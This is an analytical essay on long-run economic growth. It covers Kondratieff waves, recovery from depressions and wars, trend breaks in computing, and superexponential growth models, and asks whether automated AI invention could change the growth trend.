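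In *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017) make the boldest forecast, which is that the wave pattern itself could end. They place long waves inside much longer eras, each starting with a "production revolution": first the agricultural, then the industrial, and now the Cybernetic Revolution, which they date from the 1950s. In its final phase, from the 2030s or 2040s until about the 2070s, they expect the spread of "self-regulating systems", which respond to their surroundings with little or no human help. These include AI, artificial organs and engineered immune defences. They expect medicine to lead, because ageing populations will need it and can pay for it.

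The sixth wave, in this forecast, starts in the 2020s and has a strong upswing until the 2050s, followed by a mild downswing. The seventh is feeble or never happens. The authors offer three reasons:

- Technological eras are moving faster. During the first long wave, one phase of the industrial era lasted about a century, longer than the wave. The final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution would last only 25 to 30 years, less than a wave.
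- Better methods of regulation, spreading around an integrated world, would allow governments to manage the economy more effectively.
- Older populations would be more conservative and would slow technical change by the end of the century.

The wave would thus end with calmer and slower growth, almost the opposite of what most people expect when they hear that AI might break an economic pattern. The second reason is close to Forrester's theory, in which better information would reduce overbuilding. The first is an analogy with very little support. Grinin and colleagues assume that the phases of each era keep roughly the same proportions, so they scale the phases of the industrial era (about 170, 130, 100, 60, 40 and 25 years) down to the present one. Grinin (2019), in *Kondratieff Waves, Technological Modes, and the Theory of Production Revolutions*, suggests that comparing his theory of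 eras with long-wave theory can partly verify both, since the two are independent. But both rest on the same few episodes of industrial history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than he thinks.

The forecast also depends heavily on when the final phase of the revolution starts. Grinin and colleagues expect long waves to end if it starts in the 2030s, but if it starts in the 2040s, they consider a seventh wave highly possible, with a long and powerful upswing.

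### Would continuous invention close the gap?

A simpler argument for the end of the wave starts from the idea that growth slows because one cluster of innovations runs out before the next is ready. If machines could invent all the time, the next cluster would always be ready and there would be no slow phase.

Automated invention could change the long wave in this way only if innovations cluster because inventions are scarce. But Kondratiev believed that people make an especially large number of important inventions during the slow phase and usually apply them on a large scale only at the start of the next upswing. Roy Rothwell, who studied innovation and employment, similarly noted that the inventions on Gerhard Mensch's lists are more spread out in time than the innovations, which suggests that something other than invention determines when firms bring them to market. He proposed the pressures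 of capital accumulation and falling profitability. The lists are weak evidence, given the doubts about whether innovations cluster at all, but if they do, the delay seems to come after the invention.

More inventions might make the waves bigger if firms take up new ones only during fast phases. If one important invention arrives each year, 25 are waiting after 25 slow years. If machines triple that rate, 75 are waiting, and the next upswing starts with three times as much to build. Unless firms can spread the work out, they will compete for the same engineers, materials and credit, and the overbuilding could be worse than before.

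The best reply in defense of the argument is that better inventions could also lead firms to switch sooner. Suppose a firm keeps its old product until a new technology would earn more. If the old product earns 12 percent a year and its return falls by half a percentage point annually, a new technology that returns 8 percent, after allowing for risk, becomes attractive after eight years. If automated research raises that return to 10 percent, the firm switches after four. The slow phase would be shorter, but it might not disappear, because firms with similar products and lenders would still tend to switch at about the same time.

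Finance and institutions could keep the wave going in the same way. A steady flow of promising technologies does not make lending steady, and it gives lenders a new reason for optimism every year. Voters and legislators will not adapt more quickly just because inventions arrive faster. Grinin and colleagues even deny that new technologies directly start upswings. In their account, gold discoveries in California and Australia set off the second wave, higher wheat prices the third and postwar reconstruction the fourth, while new technologies helped sustain growth once it had begun. If they are right, the lack of a trigger might still delay an upswing for decades, even if machines supplied every invention it needed.

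Machine invention might not be continuous, either. Many human researchers work independently on different problems, which smooths out their combined results. If most automated research depended on a few AI systems, its output might jump whenever a much better system appeared and then level off as the easier discoveries ran out. Many industries would get new technologies at the same time, which could create clusters of innovations even in an economy that had none before.

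## Did wars and depressions change the growth trend?

Korotayev and Tsirel replaced the years from 1914 to 1946 with averages in their search for a long wave. Those years are also the hardest test of the growth trend, because they include two world wars and the worst depression on record. After 1946, American growth was close to its old rate. Most other rich countries grew faster for decades than they had before, so the American result looks less like a general rule.

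### The American record since 1870

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) combines the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of American GDP per person before 1929 with official figures since then. In 2009 dollars, GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, staying close to a trend of 2 percent growth a year.

The largest drop below the trend line came during the Great Depression. Jones puts the fall in GDP per person at nearly 20 percent in four years, which looks too low. In the official national accounts, total output fell by about 26 percent between 1929 and 1933 while the population grew by about 3 percent, so output per person fell by roughly 28 percent.

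The recovery is easier to judge against a path that starts at the 1929 level and rises by 2 percent a year. On the official figures, output per person was about a third below this path in 1933. By 1939 it had passed its 1929 level, but the path had risen by 22 percent, so a gap of about 16 percent remained. War production then closed the gap. In 1944, output per person was nearly 40 percent above the path, although much of that output was weapons, which count toward GDP like any other product. Output per person fell sharply when the war ended, and in 1950 it was a little under 10 percent above the path. The Depression lowered incomes for many years, but no lasting loss is visible in these figures.

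Jones's averages for different periods show how steady growth was, and how steady it was not.

| Period | Average growth of US GDP per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

Income grew almost half a percentage point a year faster after 1929 than before. The difference is easy to miss on a chart that covers a 17-fold increase, but over 78 years it made income about 43 percent higher than the old rate would have.

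Twenty years earlier, the same economist had found a change in the opposite direction. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

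The different end dates explain little of the disagreement. GDP per person would have had to grow by about 3.6 percent a year between 1987 and 2007 to raise the average since 1929 from 1.75 to 2.23 percent, but it grew by roughly 2 percent. Most of the difference must therefore come from the two sets of historical estimates. The choice between them changes estimated growth after 1929 by about half a percentage point a year, as much as the apparent acceleration in the later paper.

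The statistical evidence for a steady trend is also weaker than it looks on the chart. Jones's 1995 tests found no significant change in the American growth rate. One test compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, leaving out the Depression and the war. Growth was 0.1 percentage points faster in the later period. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.69 points slower to 1.88 points faster, so the test could not rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

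The 2 percent trend is an average over fast and slow periods, so a straight line on the chart does not mean that the economy usually grows at 2 percent. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) uses wavelets to describe American growth as alternating between fast regimes, associated with booms or bubbles, and slow ones that include plateaus and recessions.

### Why lost output can come back

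Output fell in the Depression mostly because factories and workers stood idle. The factories were still there and people still knew how to run them, so output could recover once demand returned.

War destroys capital as well. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, explains why even this need not change the trend. In a common version of it, output is

Y = K^(1/3)(AN)^(2/3)

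where K is capital, N is the number of workers and A is again the level of technology. Suppose a war destroys half the capital but leaves the workers and the technology unharmed. Output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or about 79 percent of its old level. Each remaining unit of capital now produces about 59 percent more than before (0.79/0.5 ≈ 1.59), and the return on a new machine rises in the same proportion.

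This makes rebuilding fast at first. Suppose that before the war, yearly investment was 8 percent of the capital stock, just enough to replace worn-out equipment and keep up with growth in the workforce and technology. If people still save the same share of their income after the war, investment is about 12.7 percent of the smaller capital stock. Capital then grows 4.7 percentage points faster than normal and output about 1.6 points faster, so income per person grows at 3.6 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The extra growth shrinks as capital becomes less scarce. After 25 years, output is about 5 percent below its old path and income per person is growing at about 2.3 percent a year.

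Actual adjustment may be quicker than this. Jones estimated in 1995 that a permanent increase in a country's investment rate raises its growth for only eight to ten years.

A disaster could also interrupt invention. Suppose research stops for five years during which technology would have grown by 2 percent a year, and research effort then returns to where it would otherwise have been. Technology is then about 9 percent below its old path. Whether it catches up depends on β, the strength of diminishing returns to research in the idea production function. If β is zero, technology grows at 2 percent again and never makes up the loss, which is a level shift. If β is 1, the discoveries that researchers missed are easier than the ones they would otherwise be working on, so technology grows at about 2.2 percent at first and slowly catches up. The long-run growth rate is unchanged in both cases.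 To change it, a disaster would need a lasting effect on the research process, for example on how quickly research effort grows.

### Invention in the 1930s and 1940s

American research continued through the Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* in a 2003 paper. He estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by about 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with about 2.0 percent from 1919 to 1929 and 1.9 percent from 1948 to 1973. Field measured from 1929 to 1941 because productivity figures for the worst Depression years mostly reflect idle factories.

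The number of scientists and engineers in American manufacturers' research laboratories also rose, from about 11,000 in 1933 to almost 28,000 in 1940. Field gave a lot of weight too to the highways that governments built through the 1930s, which let trucking companies and railways reorganise how they moved goods.

In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer disputed Field's ranking, rejecting the claim that productivity grew faster in the 1930s than at any other time in the century. They covered more industries and made better allowance for the rising quality of the workforce, which left less growth to count as technical progress. Neither side disputes that technology kept advancing at a respectable pace while millions of people were out of work, and that advance matters more for the growth trend than the ranking does.

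Field estimates that productivity growth fell to about 1.3 percent a year for 1941–1948, and he later argued that mobilisation for the Second World War held back the economy's long-run potential. Factories switched to making weapons and then back again, and much of what managers learned about building bombers was of little use in peacetime.

But the war also brought an enormous public research program. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicine and many other problems. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used patents to identify the places and technologies that received the agency's money. They found that the more funding a place had received for a technology, the faster its invention in that technology grew after the war. The effect lasted until at least the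 1970s and also appeared in high-tech employment and new businesses. American invention as a whole shifted toward the technologies the agency had funded.

These results show that a temporary burst of research can have effects for decades. But Gross and Sampat compared some places and technologies with others, so their results don't establish that the country invented more in total. A cluster could have grown partly by attracting engineers who would otherwise have invented something elsewhere. The wartime program clearly changed where Americans did research and what they worked on, but its effect on the national growth rate is much less certain.

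### Are shocks to output permanent?

Economists have argued for decades about whether output returns to its old path after a shock. As Papell and Prodan, both then at the University of Houston, recount, the usual view before 1982 was that output fluctuates around a fixed straight line. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser challenged it that year in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*. The two views can be written as equations for y, the logarithm of output per person, in year t:

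- Fixed trend: y(t) = a + gt + u(t). The deviation u(t) fades over time, so output returns to the line.
- Permanent shocks: y(t) = y(t−1) + g + e(t). Each year's growth is g plus a shock e(t), and output never makes up for a bad shock except through good luck later.

If a recession cuts output by 10 percent, output should grow faster under the first equation until it returns to its trend line, while under the second it stays 10 percent below where it would have been. Nelson and Plosser tested 14 long American series, including output, wages and prices, and could not reject the second equation for 13 of them.

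The two equations have the same average growth rate, g, so Nelson and Plosser's argument was about level shifts. Even if they were right, the Depression could have made Americans permanently poorer without changing the growth trend.

Pierre Perron replied in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that a series following a straight line except for one large step is easily mistaken for one in which every shock is permanent. When he allowed for a one-time drop in 1929, he rejected Nelson and Plosser's conclusion for most of their series. In postwar output figures, he allowed for a fall in the growth rate after 1973. On his account, the economy follows a stable trend line, and very large events shift it or change its slope once or twice a century.

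Perron chose his break dates after looking at the history, which biased his tests against permanent shocks. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews (1992) estimated the dates from the data and corrected for the search. This weakened the evidence against permanent shocks for many of the series but strengthened it for several others, including real national output. Francis Diebold and Abdelhak Senhadji (1996) also found that longer output records support a fixed trend. The question remains difficult, partly because the Depression and the war were so extreme that the results depend heavily on how researchers treat them.

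The answer affects how far we can trust the 2 percent line. Jones's wide confidence interval rests on the assumption that each year's growth is unrelated to growth in earlier years. If output tends to return to a fixed trend, good and bad years partly cancel out, and a century of data gives a much more precise estimate of the average growth rate. If shocks have permanent effects on output, luck explains more of why the American line is straight.

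### Other countries

In 1995, Jones ran similar tests on 14 other rich countries. In six of them, growth was significantly faster in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929. Annual growth rose by about 4 percentage points in Japan, 3 in Austria, a little over 2 in Germany and Italy, and less than 2 in Australia and Britain. Jones notes that all of these countries except Australia had suffered severely in the war.

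He suggests that the cause was scarce capital, as in the Solow model, and that the Marshall Plan, an American aid program, also helped. If so, growth should have slowed as countries finished rebuilding, and it did. Japan's growth rate fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade between 1950 and 1988, and Germany's fell by about 1.5.

But rebuilding alone would only return a country to its old path. In *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, Ben-David and Papell (1995) examined whether growth then returned to its old rate. They studied up to 130 years of output figures for 16 countries, fitting each country with a trend line whose level and slope could change once, in a year estimated from the data. Most countries had grown fairly steadily for decades until output suddenly dropped. The breaks clustered around the world wars and the start of the Great Depression. Afterwards,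 output per person in most countries grew about twice as fast as before for many decades, even after it had passed its old path.

This is a serious problem for the idea that growth always returns to its old rate, but it does not show that war makes economies more inventive. In 1945, Japan and most of western Europe were short of capital and well behind the United States in technology. They could grow quickly for a long time by adopting American methods, and freer trade after the war made this easier. Because they had been behind the United States before the war too, they could pass their own prewar growth path and still have plenty of foreign technology left to adopt.

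A test that allows only one break can also miss a later slowdown, because the wars were so disruptive that the test usually places its single break there. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell therefore allowed two breaks in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (1998). They rejected the permanent-shock view for three quarters of the countries, about 50 percent more countries than with one break. Around half of the countries slowed down after their postwar break. But most countries, including most of those that slowed, were still growing faster after the second break than in the decades before the first.

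Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, used more than 139 years of data to test whether the trend in GDP per person never changed, shifted in level but not in slope, or changed in both. The results were evidence against constant long-run growth.

The steady 2 percent trend is therefore mainly American. Jones has good reason to use the United States, which has represented the technological frontier for about a century. Growth there depends mostly on new ideas, whereas growth in countries behind the frontier mixes invention and copying. That makes the American record more relevant to automated invention.

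But choosing the United States also hides a lot. No enemy bombed its main industrial cities, so its record is little help in understanding how an economy recovers from physical destruction. It gained scientists who fled Europe, so part of its success in these years came at Europe's expense. We also choose it because we know how its economy turned out. Someone choosing a leading economy to follow in 1870 might well have picked Britain, then the foremost industrial power, and Britain's growth rate did change.

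Choosing only rich countries hides even more. In *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. They found lasting losses of about 4 to 16 percent of output after banking crises, currency crises, civil wars and breakdowns of government. Countries had typically regained very little even ten years later, and only civil wars were followed by a partial rebound.

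Those losses are level shifts, but repeated crises can still reduce average growth over a long period. A country that permanently loses 8 percent of its output every 20 years, and otherwise grows at 2 percent a year, averages about 1.6 percent a year. Its income would follow a slower trend even if its underlying growth rate never changed.

Cerra and Saxena's results also make the American recovery from the Depression look unusual. War production helped to bring output back to its earlier trend in the 1940s. The United States had no comparable boost after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and it did not recover in the same way. Output per hour grew by only 1.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2013, and Jones attributed most of the slow growth to the recession.

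### Did computing progress smoothly through wars and depressions?

Some forecasters make a stronger claim about technology than economists make about income. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has long argued that computing improves exponentially and that the world wars and the Great Depression had no visible effect on its progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that the computing speed available at a given cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His curve steepens without a sudden break.

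In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus gives a very different picture of the years before 1945. He collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He relied mostly on how long early machines took to add numbers, and used standard tests of more complicated tasks for later ones. He then linked the different measures into one series.

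The typical computing machine of 1900–1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. By the same measure, the typical machine was about 1,700 times as fast in the 1940s and about 118,000 times as fast in the 1950s. Nordhaus estimates that computing productivity improved by around 3 percent a year before the 1940s, probably close to the average for the whole economy, and by an average of 45 percent a year after 1945. The best-fitting year for the break is 1944, although the data cannot clearly distinguish it from nearby years.

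His estimates of the price of computing power, after allowing for general inflation, imply the following halving times.

| Period | Years for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | no clear downward trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

The early figures are crude. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. An error of that size could not account for the break, because spread over 40 years it would change the growth rate by less than 3 percentage points a year, while the growth rates before and after the war differ by about 40 points.

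Kurzweil is right that neither the Depression nor the wars stopped computing from improving. But progress was slow until the mid-1940s, then suddenly sped up, and its rate varied a lot after that. Kurzweil's doubling every three years before 1950 is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's 3 percent a year, which gives a doubling roughly every 23 years.

The timing also suggests that the Second World War had some effect. According to Nordhaus, engineers developed the main elements of the first computers around the beginning of the war, including electrical relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of a stored program. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer that began work in 1946, because it needed artillery tables. But engineers were already building relay machines in 1939, so the war may have brought the break forward or only coincided with it, and one series with one break is not enough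 to tell which.

The trend break in computing was far larger than any in income. American income per person grew only modestly faster after the war than before 1929, partly because computers were a tiny part of the economy. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Even a very large acceleration in one technology can therefore have almost no visible effect on GDP.

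### What these shocks can test

The Depression left people and machines idle, and the wars destroyed capital and moved researchers to military work. The American economy lost a great deal of output but later returned to its old growth rate, while the European and Japanese economies grew faster than before for decades afterwards. This history gives little support to predictions that a recession, or even a major war, would permanently end technical progress.

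None of these events tested what would happen if machines took over research, because human scientists and engineers did most of the work before, during and after each one. The wartime research program came closest, since it greatly increased research effort in a few years. But it did so by paying more people, and the country had only so many scientists. Automated invention could remove that limit, so the steady growth rate after 1945 is not evidence of whether growth would then stay steady or speed up.

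Postwar recoveries make such a change harder to detect. Japanese growth stayed above its old rate for decades without any change in who or what did the inventing. If automated invention arrived while a country was rebuilding or adopting foreign technology, fast growth alone would not show that automated invention had caused it.

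## Have new technologies changed the growth trend before?

American income per person has grown at an almost constant rate since 1870, but over thousands of years the growth of world output has sped up. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3 percent. Growth is called superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising.

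Extending the American line gives growth of about 2 percent a year until 2100, while extending the longer curve gives another tenfold rise in the growth rate within decades, to 30 percent a year, which Davidson calls explosive growth. Experts mostly extend the American line. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, their average forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century and nothing earlier.

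### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled estimates of world population going back a million years. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so population is a rough guide to output before then.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
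| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 |

Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate rose about eightfold. The older figures fit this pattern less closely. Population grew more slowly after AD 1 than after 1000 BC, although there were more than three times as many people.

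Kremer explains the acceleration with a feedback loop. An invention such as a better plough lets the same land feed more people. Population then grows until income per person has fallen back to its old level, as Thomas Malthus had argued. The larger population contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries allow it to grow further. Each discovery can benefit the whole population because any number of people can use an idea at once.

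In the simplest version of the model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. This is the idea production function with everyone counted as a researcher, λ set to 1 and β set to 0. Population keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. A date at which a quantity in a model would become infinite is called a singularity, and the model must fail before then.

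In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. They predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). But world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World at the end of the last ice age. If more people mean more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the regions that started with the most people. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in the order of their starting populations. This supports the theory, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate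 and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Roodman used world output instead of population. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power, with random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. A power of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, and a power of 1 would match Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimates the power at about 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. A power of 0.55 is still enough to produce a singularity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a revised version, keeps the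 2047 date.

I would not put much weight on the date. *Mathematical Analysis* is one of several works that fit similar curves and get different answers.

 

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits world output from 1000 to 1955 with a curve that reaches infinity in 1972. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that the best curve of this type for his data reached infinity in 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the date at 2052, plus or minus ten years. The date also depends on the period used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth from 500 to 1000 points to about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 points to the late twentieth century.

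Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing the next figure with thousands of simulated futures. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. So growth accelerated more during the Industrial Revolution than the earlier trend can explain. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. World growth had peaked in the boom after the Second World War, and Roodman acknowledges that it was slower and steadier over the following fifty years than the model predicts. On his curve, output would have multiplied by about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

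Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is nonetheless 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt. Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a hint that growth is unstable, and thinks a factor missing from the model would keep output from becoming infinite.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He combined these "growth modes" in two ways. One adds them together, and the other, which he prefers, also allows a new mode to take over suddenly or gradually.

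| Growth mode | Doubling time when modes are added | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, the economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks, though this is a guess from two transitions. The preferred version has also matched actual growth poorly since Hanson published it. It implies that growth should be speeding up toward a doubling every 6.3 years, or almost 12 percent a year, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

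In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the early data can support any of these curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

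A 50% error in one population estimate can make the early acceleration disappear. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, 50% more than the table gives, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed instead. In the discussion of the essay, Garfinkel reported a regression on population up to 1700 that put the power in the growth equation between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes plain exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate for output.

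Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were unreliable but still preferred the view that growth accelerated smoothly. He argued that a model with several jumps has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that growth after 1500 rose over centuries. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look the same, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in that period. Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but pointed out that jumps do not rule out a singularity, since Hanson's modes would also lead to one if each came faster than the last.

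Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. If productivity rises by one unit a year, it grows by 2 percent when it is at 50 and by 1 percent when it is at 100. In his account, the size of the yearly gain changed only a few times, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern is closer to Garfinkel's jumps than to Roodman's curve. It would also mean that the steady American growth trend is partly a result of well-timed increases in the yearly gain.

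The safest conclusion is that growth rose permanently around the Industrial Revolution, which nobody in this debate disputes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the older data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and that seems about right. One large change in the growth rate shows that growth isn't fixed at 2 percent, but it isn't enough to predict when the next change will come.

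### Why growth settled near 2 percent

Since 1870, Americans have adopted electricity, the internal-combustion engine, antibiotics and computers, and income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. GDP is a poor measure of the value of antibiotics, because it counts what people pay for the pills and not the years of life they gain. The idea production function explains how growth can stay steady as new technologies arrive.

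The growth rate of technology is g = δL^λA^(−β). For g to stay constant, L^λ has to rise at the same percentage rate as A^β, so that the extra research effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If research effort grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. Technology grows at g, so A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, g is 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent. Income per person would grow faster, because firms also invest more as productivity rises. If capital earns a third of national income, 1.3 percent growth in total factor productivity raises income per person by about 1.9 percent a year, close to the historical American rate.

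The economy tends to return to this rate. Suppose a run of good luck raises g to 2 percent. Research then gets harder by 6.2 percent a year (3.1 × 2), while effort still grows by only 4 percent, so growth slows again.

The formula does not include δ, the general productivity of research, which implies that a better research tool, by raising δ, has no effect on the long-run growth rate. If a new tool doubled the productivity of every researcher in the country overnight, δ would double and growth in technology would jump from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. But the easier discoveries would then run out faster, and growth would fall to about 1.7 percent after 17 years and about 1.4 percent after 50. Technology would end up about 25 percent above its old path and then grow at its old rate, which is a level shift.

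### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The figure of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, a little over 4 percent a year, but growth did not speed up. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

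If λ is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5.1 percent a year while total factor productivity rose by about 1.6 percent, so β is roughly 3.1. Each time technology doubles, the same research effort therefore produces less than an eighth as much growth.

Computer chips give a very different β. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, which is why each doubling came to need 18 times the effort. But transistor density rose by about 35 percent a year, so β is only about 0.2. Chip research became harder quickly because density doubled so often. Each doubling made the next one about 15 percent harder, and 21 doublings account for the 18-fold increase. A low β allows much faster growth from the same increase in effort, but nobody knows whether automated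 research would have a β closer to that of chips or that of the whole economy.

In 2023, Klüppel and Knott disputed the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, arguing that Bloom and his co-authors had not tested it directly (described in Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*). Their estimates put β between about −0.24 and −0.02, so existing knowledge makes further progress slightly easier. They agreed that overall research productivity had fallen, but suspected that the causes were duplicated work, a shift of research from companies to universities and worse management of research inside firms.

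If they are right, better organisation could bring back some of the lost productivity. But a β at or below zero means that difficulty did not rise, so with a 23-fold increase in effort, growth should have exploded in the twentieth century. To prevent this, bad management and duplication would have to have cancelled almost the entire increase.

Ang and Madsen proposed a different theory, using data for 26 countries from 1870 to 2010. Almeida and colleagues report that the pair also found a β close to zero, at 0.02, but that in their model a larger economy makes more kinds of product, which spreads research effort more thinly. Growth then depends on research effort per product. A lasting increase in that ratio would cause a trend break, so this theory gives more reason for hope about automated invention than Bloom's does. However, it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the American record. The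 American population grew about 2.6-fold while research effort grew 23-fold, so the number of products would have had to grow far faster than the population.

### How the two histories fit together

Kremer's loop and the steady American line can come from the same equation. The difference lies in what determines L, the research effort.

Before the nineteenth century, higher output led to more people and so to more potential inventors. Roodman gives an example in which output feeds back into everything that produces it. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which is enough to triple every input from two units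 to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because each generation reinvests in both people and ideas.

Then parents in richer countries began to have fewer children, as part of the demographic transition from high birth and death rates to low ones. Davidson dates the decisive phase of this transition to around 1880 and argues that it broke the loop, because more output no longer meant more people. Growth in research effort stopped rising with output, and without that rise the formula gives a steady growth rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent with growth having stopped increasing after 1880.

 

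The timing fits less neatly than this suggests, because world population growth kept rising until the 1960s, more than 80 years after Davidson's date. The explanation still works if what matters is the population of the rich countries, where most research took place. Output also continued to pay for more researchers because richer countries trained a growing share of their people as scientists and engineers. This let research effort grow by 4 percent a year in countries whose populations grew much more slowly. Research effort cannot outgrow population in this way forever, because the share cannot rise above 100 percent.

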